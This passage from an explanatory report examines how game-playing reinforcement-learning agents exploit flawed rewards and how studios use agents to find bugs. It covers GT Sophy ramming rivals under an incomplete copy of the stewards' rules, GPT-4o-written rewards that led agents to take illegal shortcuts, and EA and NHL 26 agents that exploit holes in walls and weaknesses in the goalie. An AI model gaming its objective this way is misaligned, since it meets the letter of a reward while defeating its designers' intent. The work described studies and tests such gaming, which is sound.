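The reward was flawed because the agents trained on an incomplete copy of the stewards' rules. Ramming gained places, but the stewards' rules forbade it. Neither account explains which contacts went unpenalized or how many places the agents gained by ramming. The drivers experienced the ramming directly, which is good evidence that it happened, but outsiders can't check which rule failed.

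In the remaining week, Sony AI changed the reward and trained new agents. Agents now received a small penalty for every contact, whoever was at fault. The penalty was larger for hitting a car from behind and, at Sarthe, for other contacts that were probably the agent's fault. Raising the penalty for all contact there had made the agent very timid.

Some algebra helps to explain why this combination worked better. Suppose that gaining a place is worth $V$, that the agent can always gain it by shoving, and that a fair attempt also succeeds but causes accidental contact with probability $q$. If every contact costs $C$, shoving doesn't pay when $C > V$, and a fair attempt is still worthwhile when $qC < V$. The penalty therefore has to satisfy

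$$V < C < \frac{V}{q}$$

For a clumsy driver with $q = 0.8$, the upper limit is only $1.25V$, so a penalty large enough to stop shoving can easily stop passing as well. At $q = 0.1$, the upper limit is $10V$. This fits Sony AI's explanation that a penalty on all contact no longer made the agents timid because they had become better at driving near other cars and had trained against better opponents. The extra penalties for clear faults also help, because they increase the total penalty for shoving without increasing the penalty for accidental contact. A shove that escapes those rules still incurs the small penalty, but this deters the agent only if the penalty is larger than the gain from the shove.

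### Removing the collision penalties

Wurman and colleagues later tested the penalties on the version of GT Sophy that raced in October 2021. They trained some agents without the penalty that applied to any contact, and others with no collision penalties at all. Each agent drove in ten seven-lap team races at Sarthe against copies of the October agent. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contacts that stewards might penalise.

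Agents became notably more aggressive as penalties were removed, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. The paper plots these results without printing the values. The axis for questionable collisions goes up to 120, compared with 50 on a similar plot for agents that trained against different opponents, so removing penalties probably had a larger effect than changing the opponents.

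The choice of training opponents also affected how the agents drove. Agents that had raced only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions because they had met too little variety. Those trained against aggressive agents learned to stay away from other cars and were less competitive. Racing only against copies of itself would not have prepared GT Sophy for people either, because a person may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. An agent that doesn't allow for this will hit them from behind and be blamed for the collision.

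### The July and October races

Four GT Sophy cars raced four top Japanese players on 2 July 2021. The agents received two collision infractions and one warning between them, and the humans received one infraction. The humans won 86 points to 70.

Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends that the agents lost because they had become too timid (*Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer sportsmanlike conduct*). Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) gives more detail. At Sarthe, the agents drove too slowly when an opponent was 40 to 80 metres ahead, too far away to be a danger. They had rarely met this situation in training, and they relied too much on a signal that showed only whether any car was within 75 metres. On the last lap, one agent passed Tomoaki Yamanaka and then braked as he came back past. In training, its opponents had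 been too slow to catch up again, so it had little experience of defending a place.

These causes lie mainly in the training, but the collision penalties may have contributed, since an agent has a reason to be cautious only if contact is penalized. Sony AI removed the misleading signal, added practice at catching distant cars and trained stronger opponents. It also added a test that recreated Yamanaka's pass, so the team could reject agents that braked.

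In the October rematch, GT Sophy won by 104 points to 52. At Sarthe it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The agents had become much more competitive, but these few incidents don't show that they had learned to drive more cleanly. The crowded start at Sarthe was so difficult that Sony AI used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres. One GT Sophy car still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but it recovered to win the race.

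### Conduct and rewards since 2022

Sony released GT Sophy to players of Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023. Peter Wurman told Digital Trends that in the earlier races the agent had sometimes put two tyres on the grass. This was legal because the game counted a car as off course only when at least three tyres were out. But Polyphony Digital wanted the agent to set a good example of racing style, so Sony AI changed its training to keep it within the lines more often.

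*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists the reward terms of a more recent GT Sophy. The off-course penalty now applies when a single tyre leaves the track. Collisions still have two kinds of penalty, a fixed one for any contact and a larger one based on speed and an estimate of who was at fault. This version drops the tyre-slip penalty and adds penalties to discourage sudden steering and rapid changes of direction.

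The same researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, write rewards from a request to win races while obeying the rules and being a good sport. Some of the resulting agents took illegal shortcuts, so the researchers measured time off the track as well as time in contact with other cars. They counted an agent as last if it exceeded limits based on GT Sophy's results. When a person gave feedback on the best agent in each round, all ten runs produced an agent within the limits, and three beat GT Sophy's average finishing position. When a language model gave the feedback, only three runs stayed within the limits. Today's models are much stronger, so that failure rate may be out of date.

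Lee and colleagues also considered collisions when choosing among versions of their camera-based agent. Among the versions that spent less time in collisions than a human champion did in their worst recorded race, they picked the one with the largest winning margin. At Sarthe, the chosen agent still spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion usually did, which the limit allowed because it was based on the champion's worst race rather than a typical one.

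Sony has continued to adjust the agent since its release. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the company trained version 2.1, released in March 2025, to show more sportsmanship. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025, and Polyphony Digital described its racing behaviour as the most authentic so far. The retrospective gives no collision figures for either version. It also describes a way to adjust a trained GT Sophy, for example to stay on course, using as few as 100 laps of extra data, where an older method needed 80,000.

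## Electronic Arts' map tests: agents that look for missing walls and traps

The exploits in Roller Champions, hide-and-seek and Gran Turismo surprised researchers who were working on something else. SEED, a research group at Electronic Arts, looked for faults on purpose. It trained agents to move around game maps and studied their paths, expecting to find missing walls, traps and unintended shortcuts.

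Electronic Arts turned to agents because testing by hand takes so long. The shooter Battlefield V has 601 features that need testing, according to *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing in AAA Games* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023). Testing them all by hand would take about half a million hours, or 300 years of work for one person. Even playing every combination of map and mode for just one hour takes 2,304 hours, according to conference slides by Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2020). That is a day's work for 288 people. Maps also keep changing during development, so testers have to repeat much of this work.

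### A wall that stops nobody

A wall in a game usually has a surface that players see and a *collision mesh*, an invisible shape that stops them. If a developer forgets the mesh, the wall looks solid but anyone can walk through it. The paper that goes with the slides, *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes four small test maps. In one, the researchers left the collision mesh off a wall. Another had a similar layout, with five areas that trapped any character who entered. The other two tested jumping and climbing, and one of these had moving platforms.

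The agents used the same kinds of input as a player with a game controller. They observed their own motion, their position relative to the goal, and the results of 12 *ray casts*, which are straight lines that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle. They earned a reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. If $d_t$ is the distance to the goal at step $t$, the rewards along a path add up, before discounting and apart from a constant factor, to

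$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - d_T$$

The total reward depends only on where the agent starts and finishes, so walking back and forth earns nothing. Discounting makes training favour shorter routes, including one that goes through a wall.

A person who sees a wall usually walks around it, but the agents may not have detected the wall, since ray casts in most engines detect only collision meshes. Bergdahl and colleagues argue more generally that agents are good at finding exploits because they are not guided by how people are supposed to play.

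Heat maps of the agents' positions show the shortcut. After 5 million training steps, the agents were spread evenly over the map. Once fully trained, they followed a nearly optimal path through the faulty wall. The heat maps would not have shown such a path through a hole far from any goal, because the reward would not have drawn agents through it.

Finding traps requires a different signal, because an agent in a trap never reaches its goal. Bergdahl and colleagues plotted where each training episode ended. Episodes that ran out of time formed clusters in all five trap areas, and a person could pick these out by eye. The researchers had built the traps and knew where to look, so we can't tell from this result how many they would have found on an unfamiliar map.

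### The comparison with scripted testers

Studios already test maps automatically with scripted characters. These usually follow a *navigation mesh*, or navmesh, a model of the walkable surfaces that developers generate in advance for computer-controlled characters. On the map with the faulty wall, the scripted tester kept to its navmesh and never found the shortcut. Navmeshes also rarely cover the corners where players get stuck, because developers don't expect players to go there.

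Scripted testers also have advantages, since they are predictable, repeat a test exactly and need no training. The learning agents needed between 50 million and 1 billion frames of play, depending on the map. Bergdahl and colleagues estimate that their system carried out as many actions per second as 3,000 people, but this compares only the number of actions, and a person with a plan achieves much more with each one.

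The comparison also doesn't show whether learning mattered. The scripted tester missed the hole because it was confined to the navmesh, but an agent that pressed buttons at random would, like the trained agent, not have been confined to it. Bergdahl and colleagues did not test a random agent, but the group did in its next project.

### Rewarding agents for going somewhere new

In the next project, *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for going to places that agents had rarely visited, and gave them no goal to reach. 320 agents explored the map at once. It was 500 metres square and 50 metres high, with elevators, climbable walls and chains of difficult jumps.

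The system kept a shared list of visited points. When an agent was more than 5 metres from every point on the list, the system added its position as a new point with a visit count of 1. Otherwise it raised the count $N_i$ of the nearest point $i$ by one. The agent then received

$$R_t = R_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{N_i}{N_{\max}}\right)$$

with $R_{\max} = 0.5$ and $N_{\max} = 500$. The first visit to a point earned 0.499, the 250th earned 0.25 and the 500th earned nothing. If the count rose at every step, an agent that stood still would use up its point in 500 steps, or 10 seconds of play. All the agents together could collect only about 125 from one point. By contrast, the wall-skating reward in Roller Champions never ran out.

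Each episode lasted one minute. The agent then restarted from listed points where a character had stood on something solid, more often from rarely visited ones. This let agents continue from the edge of the explored area without walking there again.

The learning agents covered 90 percent of the map in about 24 hours. Agents that acted at random, with the same restarts, reached only the easily accessible areas. The learning agents covered more of the map when they received a first-person camera picture as well as ray casts.

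The 90 percent figure is approximate. The researchers estimated that about 25,000 points were reachable, and they counted everything within 5 metres of a visited point as explored. The character was 1.7 metres tall and could fit through a gap much smaller than that, so an "explored" wall could have a hole that no agent had tried.

Other results suggest the agents may not need to learn. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, also restarted agents from saved positions but had them act at random from there. Their method covered a city map 1.5 kilometres square in 10 hours on one machine. A learning agent with a curiosity reward and the same restarts did better at first but then fell behind.

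Lu and colleagues restarted their random agents every 128 steps, while Gordillo's ran for 3,000 steps, which gave them time to wander off. Lu and colleagues also used a different curiosity reward, based on how badly a neural network predicts features of what the agent observes. Neither study tested the other's best method, so learning may still be worthwhile on maps that require long sequences of precise jumps. For many maps, though, random button presses with frequent restarts are probably a good first choice, and much simpler than learning.

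### Finding the fault in the data

Gordillo and colleagues planted some faults in their map, including missing collision boxes and surfaces that froze the player in place. They then built several displays to help a designer find the faults.

In one test, the designer draws a boundary around the playable area. When an agent crosses it, the episode ends, and the system saves the agent's path if it crossed at a new place. One saved path led through a section of wall whose collision box the researchers had removed. Another revealed a fault they had not planted, in which agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. The team fixed this by closing the gap.

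Designers could also mark regions inside the map that players should not be able to enter. The agents found a way into one of two such regions and never entered the other.

The system also recorded which points agents had moved between, so a designer could pick two places and ask for a route. A route to the top of one platform bypassed the elevator because agents could climb the sloping walls at one corner. After the team changed the slope, the route used the elevator.

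To find traps, the system counted how many episodes ended at each point and marked the outliers. It found every planted trap and a gap between two platforms that the researchers had overlooked.

The unplanned faults are the stronger evidence, because nobody could have tuned the search to find them. But SEED built this map for the experiment, and Gordillo and colleagues don't report how many false alarms a designer would have to sort through.

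### Reaching a fault and recognising it

An agent that walks through a faulty wall collects its reward and continues. It cannot report that the wall should have stopped it, so someone has to notice the path in a heat map or write a rule that flags it.

A *test oracle* is the check that labels a behaviour as wrong. In *Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games*, Wilkins and Stathis (2022) divide automated bug detection into exploring the game and identifying the bugs, and note that identification has mostly relied on hand-written rules. In *Inspector*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that explored two games using only screenshots. The agent stood on thin air in one game and walked into a rock in the other, but the system had no test oracle to detect bugs, so people had to recognise these as faults.

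Simple oracles for movement can use the character's position and speed:

| Check | Fault it can catch | Possible false alarm | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the character outside the map? | A hole in the outer wall | A boundary drawn too tightly | A hole between two rooms |
| Is it moving impossibly fast? | A physics engine that throws players into the air | An explosion that is supposed to push players | A shortcut at walking speed |
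| Has it stopped making progress? | A trap | An agent that hasn't learned to climb | A trap with a slow way out |
| Is it far from the navmesh? | A climbable boundary wall | A ledge that players may use | A fault on walkable ground |

In Quake III, a speed check set at 320 units per second would have flagged strafe jumping almost at once. It would also have flagged rocket-jumping, which id Software decided to keep.

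Lu and colleagues used the navmesh check to flag any position more than 3 metres from the navmesh. On a small map, this exposed a boundary wall that agents could climb and then fall off, one of two faults the researchers had planted. On larger maps, it flagged the tops of tall structures from which agents could drop into unintended areas.

Another kind of oracle compares two descriptions of the same map. In *Validating Navmesh using Geometry*, Raghavan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) worked out the walkable space in Ubisoft games from the terrain and collision meshes, then looked for places where the navmesh differed. They used reinforcement learning only to choose where to look. The system found 92.6 percent of the known faults, compared with 87.9 percent for random checking, and used just over half as many samples. False alarms fell from 9.8 to 4.1 percent of reports. However, the known faults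 came from an exhaustive search that used the same comparison, so they exclude any fault it can't detect. For example, if someone forgets a wall's collision mesh and then regenerates the navmesh, both descriptions will show open ground, and the check won't detect the fault.

AI models that interpret images could in principle recognise a fault as a person would. To test this, Celemin, Wilkins and colleagues switched off collision for some objects, let an agent explore, and had six models identify the frames that showed objects passing through each other (*Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA*, 2026). The best model caught 82 percent of the faulty frames but also flagged about 39 percent of a random selection of normal ones, often because the character was standing close to a wall. If one frame in a thousand had a fault, only about one flagged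 frame in 470 would actually have one. Newer models may do better, but Celemin and colleagues note that some frames are hard even for human testers to judge.

None of these checks would have caught the reversing Dodge in Roller Champions or box surfing in hide-and-seek, because the agents stayed where players were allowed to be, moved at plausible speeds and made excellent progress. To find exploits like these, a tester has to look for unusual ways of winning, as Electronic Arts later did in NHL 26.

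### From research to production

Gillberg and colleagues tried learning agents on two commercial games, Battlefield 2042 and the 2023 version of Dead Space. Electronic Arts already had scripted testers called AutoPlayers, which still did most of the testing. The learning agents handled only movement that was hard to script, which was flying helicopters in Battlefield and floating in zero gravity in Dead Space. AutoPlayers chose a series of target points, and the agents earned rewards for flying towards them and staying near the direct line. This made them more like Bergdahl's goal-seeking agents than Gordillo's exploring ones.

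The main difficulty was that the games kept changing. Early on, even expert players found the helicopters hard to fly, and the developers kept adjusting the handling. Gillberg and colleagues say that training directly in a game under development is virtually impossible. They started with a simple imitation of the game, then moved to a flat, stripped-down test level and finally to the real maps. They recommend training on a stable version and accepting updates only once training works. Even then, a change to the game will almost certainly require retraining the agents at some point.

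Computing power was another limit. Battlefield supports many players in one match, so the team could run 250 agents on five servers, but it could run only seven agents in Dead Space, which is a single-player game. Camera pictures had helped Gordillo's agents, but drawing a view for each of 250 agents took too much computing power. The trained policy also had to make each decision in under 100 microseconds, so the neural networks had to be small.

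Running the game faster than normal caused faults. In Battlefield, parked helicopters fell through the ground at the start of training, whereas Ubisoft had sped up Roller Champions without changing how skaters moved. A check for positions outside the map would have reported the falling helicopters as a bug, although no player would have encountered it.

It was also hard to tell whether a stuck agent had found a fault in the map or had just navigated badly. Gillberg and colleagues say that studios need better explanations of agents' behaviour, among other improvements. They conclude that adding reinforcement learning to an existing test system is possible but difficult. They do not report how many faults the agents found or how much coverage improved, so the project is better evidence of the difficulties than of the benefits.

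### Testing the code as well as the map

An agent can visit every place on a map without using much of what a player can do there. *CA2* (Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured coverage of the game's code. Its agent receives the name of a *function*, a piece of code that does one job, and tries to make the game run it. The agent observes the game's state and the *call stack*, which in this project is the list of functions the game ran in response to the agent's last action.

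The agent learns from recordings of human testers. For the survival game Crafter, the researchers recorded 300 play sessions and chose 94 functions as targets. For a simpler robot game built in the Godot engine, they recorded 200 sessions and chose 24. The best version of the agent uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. During training, it receives a target function and the recent call stacks, game states and actions, and learns to predict the tester's next action.

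| Game | Measure | Without the call stack | With the call stack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Crafter | Attempts that reached the target function | 48.8% | 56.5% |
| Crafter | Functions run at least once | 93.0% | 96.9% |
| Robot game | Attempts that reached the target function | 41.2% | 47.2% |
| Robot game | Functions run at least once | 72.0% | 79.5% |

These figures are averages over five seeds, using the most successful model from each. The gains seem real but depend on how the call stack is encoded and which learning method is used. When the researchers added up the codes for the functions in the call stack, the agent did no better than without the call stack. With two other learning methods, the call stack raised the success rate by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

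Adaikkappan and colleagues report no bug counts, and for movement faults the link between code coverage and bugs is weak. A missing collision mesh is missing data, so the collision code still runs normally, and every function can be covered while the hole remains. CA2 also leaves out functions that run at every step, since reaching them takes no skill. Quake's acceleration rule is one such function, and a test would cover it in the first moments of play without testing the angles that make strafe jumping work. CA2 seems better suited to rarely used actions, where the first problem is getting the code to run.

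Recording the call stack slowed these two small games by less than 8 percent. Adaikkappan and colleagues expect the slowdown to be a problem in larger games and suggest tracking only the functions developers care about most.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a September 2026 survey by Luo, Li and colleagues, covers both the Electronic Arts projects and CA2. It treats reaching a game state and judging whether that state is correct as separate abilities. It also describes Wuji, a 2019 system that combined reinforcement learning with evolutionary search and used four oracles (automated checks for bugs) based on 1,349 real bugs. Wuji found three new bugs in commercial combat games, and the developers confirmed them.

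When developers can write the expected behaviour as code, checking the game with that code seems more reliable than judging from pictures. The survey cites an experiment on 100 games built by AI agents. Code checks reached 92.6 percent accuracy, averaged over correct and faulty behaviour, while an AI model that watched video reached 78.4 percent.

Luo and colleagues recommend giving testers that use code to guide their search the same testing budget, then comparing the faults they expose. The same comparison would be useful for map explorers, but neither Gordillo and colleagues nor Adaikkappan and colleagues report one. Electronic Arts came closer to such a comparison with a later method, Curiosity-Conditioned Proximal Trajectories, whose agents explore near routes that expert players have demonstrated. It found more bugs than the methods it was compared with, and it highlights likely faults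 for the designer.

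## NHL 26: searching for many different ways to beat the goalie

In Electronic Arts' map tests, faults were in particular places, such as a wall without a collision mesh. In NHL 26, the company's ice hockey game, testers were looking for flaws in the computer-controlled goalie's behavior. If the goalie reacts badly to a particular approach and shot, players can learn the trick and repeat it in every match. Human playtesters search for these weaknesses in sessions that last hours, and must search again whenever developers change the goalie or the game.

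In July 2026, Fuchs and colleagues described a way to automate part of this search. They needed agents that scored often but in different ways, and a coverage reward like the one in the map tests would have added variety but reduced scoring. Their method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), trains a series of agents and does not reward new agents for shots that earlier agents found.

### One skater against the goalie

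The agent controlled one forward who started near the centre line, with only the goalie to beat. It played a development version of the game from before the release, which Electronic Arts' *EA SPORTS™ NHL® 26 Launches Worldwide Today* (2025) announced in September 2025. At each decision, the agent observed the position, speed and orientation of the puck, the net and the goalie relative to itself, along with its last eight actions.

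The researchers gave the agent some of the controls on a player's gamepad, because a trick that only a computer can perform is of little interest to a playtester. Two thumbsticks moved the skater and the hockey stick. Five buttons triggered *dekes*, fake movements that draw the goalie out of position, and the agent could press only one of these buttons at a time.

The agent acted only every five frames, and the researchers smoothed its stick movements with an exponential moving average. In the usual form of this average, with their setting of 0.2, the stick position $s_t$ that reaches the game is

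$$s_t = 0.2\,a_t + 0.8\,s_{t-1}$$

where $a_t$ is the position the agent has just chosen. Suppose the agent holds the stick fully left, at −1, and then switches to fully right, at +1. The smoothed position is −0.6 after one update and close to the centre after three, and it takes 11 updates to pass +0.8. If the agent flicked between the two extremes at every update, the smoothed stick would move only about 11 percent as far, so trembling the stick at superhuman speed would achieve very little.

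These limits are meant to rule out superhuman reactions and movements, but they probably don't do so completely. At 60 frames per second, five frames last 83 milliseconds, so the agent could respond to the goalie's movements well before a person could. The smoothing slows the agent's response on the sticks but not on the buttons. An added delay, like the one Sony AI tested with GT Sophy, would have been stricter.

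Even an agent limited to inputs a person could make may play too precisely for people to copy. In their earlier Gran Turismo project, Fuchs, Song and colleagues measured how far a person could move a steering wheel and pedals in one frame. They held the agent to that limit, and its lap times hardly changed. A top player who studied the agent's driving said that anyone trying to follow the same path would hit a wall 999 times out of 1,000. For NHL 26, the best evidence that people can repeat the agents' tricks is that human testers had already found several of them.

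### Twenty runs and only two patterns

The agent earned rewards for goals and for getting the puck closer to the net, plus a shaping reward for taking shots that the game's own formula rated as good chances. The researchers chose soft actor-critic partly for its wide exploration. In Gran Turismo, Fuchs, Song and colleagues had found that PPO needed much more data and tended to converge too early. Training on NHL 26 stopped when an agent scored on 90 percent of its attempts or went 50,000 steps without improving.

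The researchers first ran ordinary training 20 times with different seeds, and each run took between 16 and 152 minutes. Nine agents learned a snapshot (a quick shot with little backswing) from the left side of the goal, and the other 11 learned a backhand (a shot with the back of the stick's blade) from the right side.

This is what a successful training algorithm should do. Suppose one type of shot scores on 90 percent of attempts, a second on 89 percent and a third on 60 percent (invented figures). An agent that splits its attempts equally between the first and third scores 75 percent of the time, and it improves by giving up the third. An agent that learns the second has almost nothing to gain by switching to the first, so training runs with different random seeds can lead to either. But a shot that scores 60 percent of the time may still reveal a serious weakness in the goalie, and ordinary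 training gives the agent no reason to use it.

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) also note in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* that most reinforcement learning algorithms look for a single best policy. In *Playtesting*, Ariyurek, Surer and Betin-Can (2021) compare this with human testers, who remember which routes they have tried and can deliberately try another. A newly trained agent has no knowledge of earlier runs, so it can find a different route only by chance.

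Relying on chance to find strategies is slow. If one run in a hundred led to a particular strategy, a tester would need about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Even if every run were as quick as the fastest of the 20, those runs would take 80 hours.

Reruns work better in some games. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023), Fu, Du and colleagues counted distinct passing routes in a simulated football game. In a three-against-one attack, four ordinary runs produced an average of 2.7 routes, compared with 3.0 for four agents trained to differ. In an 11-a-side counter-attack, the ordinary runs produced only 1.7, compared with 3.0 or 3.3 for two versions of the paper's new method. The NHL 26 result is therefore strong evidence about that goalie and that reward, but other games may have more strategies of nearly equal value.

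### How RAID excludes earlier shots

RAID changes the reward between agents but leaves the game alone. It works as follows:

1. Start a list of known strategies. The list can be empty.
2. Train a new agent from scratch, with no reward for strategies similar to any on the list.
3. When training stops, take the agent's best version and let it play until it has scored 100 goals. Record its average shot position and its most common type of shot.
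4. Add this record to the list, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10 percent of its attempts.
5. Return to step 2 and train the next agent.

The shot position is where the puck was just before the shot. After consulting the game's developers, the researchers decided that two shots were similar if they were of the same type and no more than 2 metres apart. If $z$ is a new strategy, it counts as different from the list when, for every earlier strategy $z'$,

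$$\text{type}(z) \ne \text{type}(z') \quad \text{or} \quad \lVert \text{position}(z) - \text{position}(z') \rVert > 2\text{ m}$$

For example, suppose the first agent scores with backhands from an average position 3 metres in front of the goal line and 1 metre to the right of the goal's centre. A later agent scores with a backhand from 4 metres out and 2 metres to the right. These positions are $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$ metres apart, so the later agent earns nothing. If it moves back another metre before shooting, the distance becomes $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.2$ metres, and it earns the full reward. It would also earn the full reward for scoring with a snapshot from either place, because a snapshot is a different type of shot.

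A playtester can easily adjust the rule. Changing the radius from 2 to 4 metres quadruples the area of each excluded circle, which should produce fewer strategies but make them differ more from one another. A tester can also add known strategies to the list before the first agent trains, such as shots that the designers want players to use and exploits that the studio knows about but hasn't fixed.

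*Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier, similar method that also trains agents one after another. When an agent plays too much like an earlier one, the method replaces the game's reward with a bonus for being different. It measures difference by how unlikely the earlier agents would have been to take the same actions.

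Both the novelty bonus and the measure of difference can cause problems. Ariyurek and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for novelty may keep returning to a novel situation and neglect its task, so they cap their bonus. Fu and colleagues point out that random button presses for a footballer standing idle at the back can make two identical attacks look very different. RAID avoids both problems because it doesn't reward novelty and compares only the shots. However, an agent whose goals all fall inside excluded circles gets little guidance and has to keep exploring until it happens to score in some other way.

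### Training one agent at a time

The main alternative is to train all the agents together and make their behaviour differ as they learn. Zahavy and colleagues' DOMiNO trains one agent to maximise the ordinary reward, and trains the others to behave as differently as possible while earning at least a chosen fraction of the first agent's reward. Fuchs and colleagues decided against this partly because a playtester can picture a distance of 2 metres more easily than a fraction of the maximum reward. Joint training can also be unstable, because the measure of difference keeps changing as the agents learn. In RAID, the list stays fixed while an agent trains.

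Training agents one at a time could produce a worse collection, since an early agent might settle between two good strategies and block later agents from learning either. Fu and colleagues prove that this loss is limited. A one-at-a-time search that requires policies to be at least $\delta/2$ apart can find $M$ policies with at least as much total reward as the best set of $M$ policies that are at least $\delta$ apart.

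The proof relies on the fact that each policy the search chooses blocks at most one member of the best set. If two members were both closer than $\delta/2$ to the same policy, they would be closer than $\delta$ to each other, which the set's definition rules out. When the search makes its fifth choice, its earlier choices have blocked at most four members, so at least one of the set's five best is still available. The fifth choice is therefore at least as good as the fifth-best member, and the same reasoning applies to every other choice.

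For RAID, this means agents with 2-metre circles could together score as well as any equally large collection whose shots of the same type are more than 4 metres apart. This holds only if each agent shoots from a single spot and training finds the best remaining strategy every time, and neither is guaranteed.

Fu and colleagues found that training agents one at a time worked better than training them together. On a flat map with four landmarks, four agents trained one at a time found 3.5 landmarks on average, while four trained together found 2.0. With five agents and five landmarks, the averages were 4.5 and 2.2. Training one at a time takes longer, however, because each agent can start training only after the previous one finishes.

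### Thirty agents in 48 hours

Fuchs and colleagues ran RAID twice on a single computer. One experiment trained 30 agents in 48 hours, and the other trained 10 in 14 hours. The first ten agents in each found both patterns from the ordinary runs and eight further strategies. As the longer experiment went on, more agents failed to reach the 10 percent goal rate:

| Agents | Reached a 10% goal rate | Fell short |
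|---|---:|---:|
| 1–10 | 10 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 6 | 4 |
| 21–30 | 3 | 7 |

Each agent took 1.6 hours on average. At that rate, finding a new strategy took 1.6 hours with the first ten agents and about 5.3 hours with the last ten. The researchers stopped after 30 agents because finding new strategies had become too slow.

Later agents had more circles to avoid, but at least some failed because training got stuck while good strategies remained. A failed strategy does not go on the list of circles, so the next agent trains with the same list and a different seed. Agent 12 succeeded with the same list as agent 11, which had failed, and the last agent succeeded after three failures in a row with the same list. There may have been more strategies to find after the thirtieth agent.

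This is also why weak strategies are left off the list. If an agent gets stuck with a poor version of a good shot, adding that shot to the list would prevent later agents from learning it properly. The 10 percent cut-off is too low to identify an exploit, since a shot that fails nine times out of ten may be harmless.

When the researchers first showed RAID's results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found. The agents could still use these exploits because they were playing an outdated version. The overlap is good evidence that RAID finds weaknesses that matter to a studio. Ordinary training had produced only two patterns, so it could have found at most two of the six.

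Fuchs and colleagues do not report how many exploits the playtesters had found in total, so six might be most of them or only a few. Nor do they report any exploit that the playtesters had missed. They do not disclose which strategies were the exploits, to avoid helping players use them, so outsiders cannot check the matches. RAID's advantage is that nobody has to be present until the results are ready. It was not necessarily faster than human testers, who found their exploits in sessions lasting hours.

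The two experiments found mostly similar strategies, but in a different order. In each experiment, the eighth agent found a strategy that never appeared in the other, even though one experiment trained 30 agents. A single run of RAID therefore gives an incomplete list, so an exploit missing from a later run may still be in the game.

The search also covered only one situation, a lone skater coming from the centre line. It did not include passes between attackers, crowded play in front of the net or interference by defenders. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) describes a different kind of search that could help. It looks for varied match situations in which a football-playing AI performs badly, without training a new agent for each one.

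### Why the skating changed too

RAID compares only the end of each attack, but the agents also skated differently before that. For example, the twelfth and thirteenth agents in the longer experiment shot from almost the same place but approached from opposite sides. One used a backhand and the other a snapshot.

A scoring chance depends on the skater arriving with the puck on the correct side of the body and the goalie being out of position before the shot. An approach that opens up the goal for a snapshot may leave no room for a backhand. When RAID stops rewarding one type of shot, the agent often has to change its route, direction and fakes to make another type work.

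The evidence for this is a set of skating paths from agents the researchers selected by hand, with ten starting positions per agent. These paths show that the effect occurs, but not how often.

If two different approaches lead to the same type of shot from the same place, RAID treats them as one strategy. For example, a goalie might have one weakness against a fake to the left and another against a slow approach from the right. If both lead to the same shot, RAID will not reward an agent for exploiting the second weakness after an earlier agent has exploited the first. Fu and colleagues compare the situations that two agents pass through during play, which could distinguish the two approaches. But playtesters would find a distance between whole attacks harder to interpret than a distance between two shots.

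### Goals without a shot

Some agents surprised the researchers by scoring without shooting. A player can do this by, for example, carrying the puck over the goal line. RAID's first version recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so these goals were not recorded and later agents could earn the full reward for repeating them. The researchers fixed this by using the puck's last position before the goal when there was no shot.

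This was a fault in the record rather than the game. The developers had to decide separately whether the goals themselves were exploits.

### An agent with two shooting positions

The eighth agent in the shorter experiment revealed another fault in RAID. The agent took wrist shots, in which the player sweeps the puck forward with the stick, from one of two places, depending on where it had started. RAID averaged all 100 shot positions and drew its circle around the average. About a third of the shots fell outside the circle, so later agents could still earn rewards for repeating them.

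If the two places are $D$ metres apart, with two-thirds of the shots from the first and the rest from the second, the average position is $D/3$ from the first place and $2D/3$ from the second. When $D$ is between 3 and 6 metres, the circle covers only the first place, which matches what the researchers saw.

If the shots are split equally between the two places, their average location is halfway between them. If the places are more than 4 metres apart, both are outside the circle, so the next agent could learn exactly the same behaviour and receive the full reward. The circle would also exclude an area from which no agent had ever shot, along with any good strategy there. In other runs, agents also switched between two types of shot. RAID then records only the more common type, so later agents can still use the other.

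Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping an agent's shots with a clustering method such as k-means, which divides points into groups around several averages. RAID could then add each group to the list as a separate strategy with its own circle. This would deal with both places and both types of shot, but someone would have to choose the number of groups.

### Deciding which goals are exploits

RAID produces a list of ways to score, and a person still has to decide which of them are exploits. A high goal rate is not enough to identify an exploit. A skater who is alone with the goalie and makes a clever fake should score fairly often, but a shot might score just as often because the goalie fails to react to it, and the agent receives the same reward for both kinds of goal.

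A playtester therefore has to watch the attacks and judge whether the goalie made a believable mistake and whether players would enjoy scoring or conceding that way.

The developers kept improving the goalie after the game's release. The update notes in Electronic Arts' *EA SPORTS™ NHL 26* list better goalie reactions to shots from sharp angles and to dump-ins, in which a player sends the puck deep into the opponents' end. The notes don't mention RAID, and these changes may have come from player complaints or ordinary testing.

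## Why designers and testers miss these exploits

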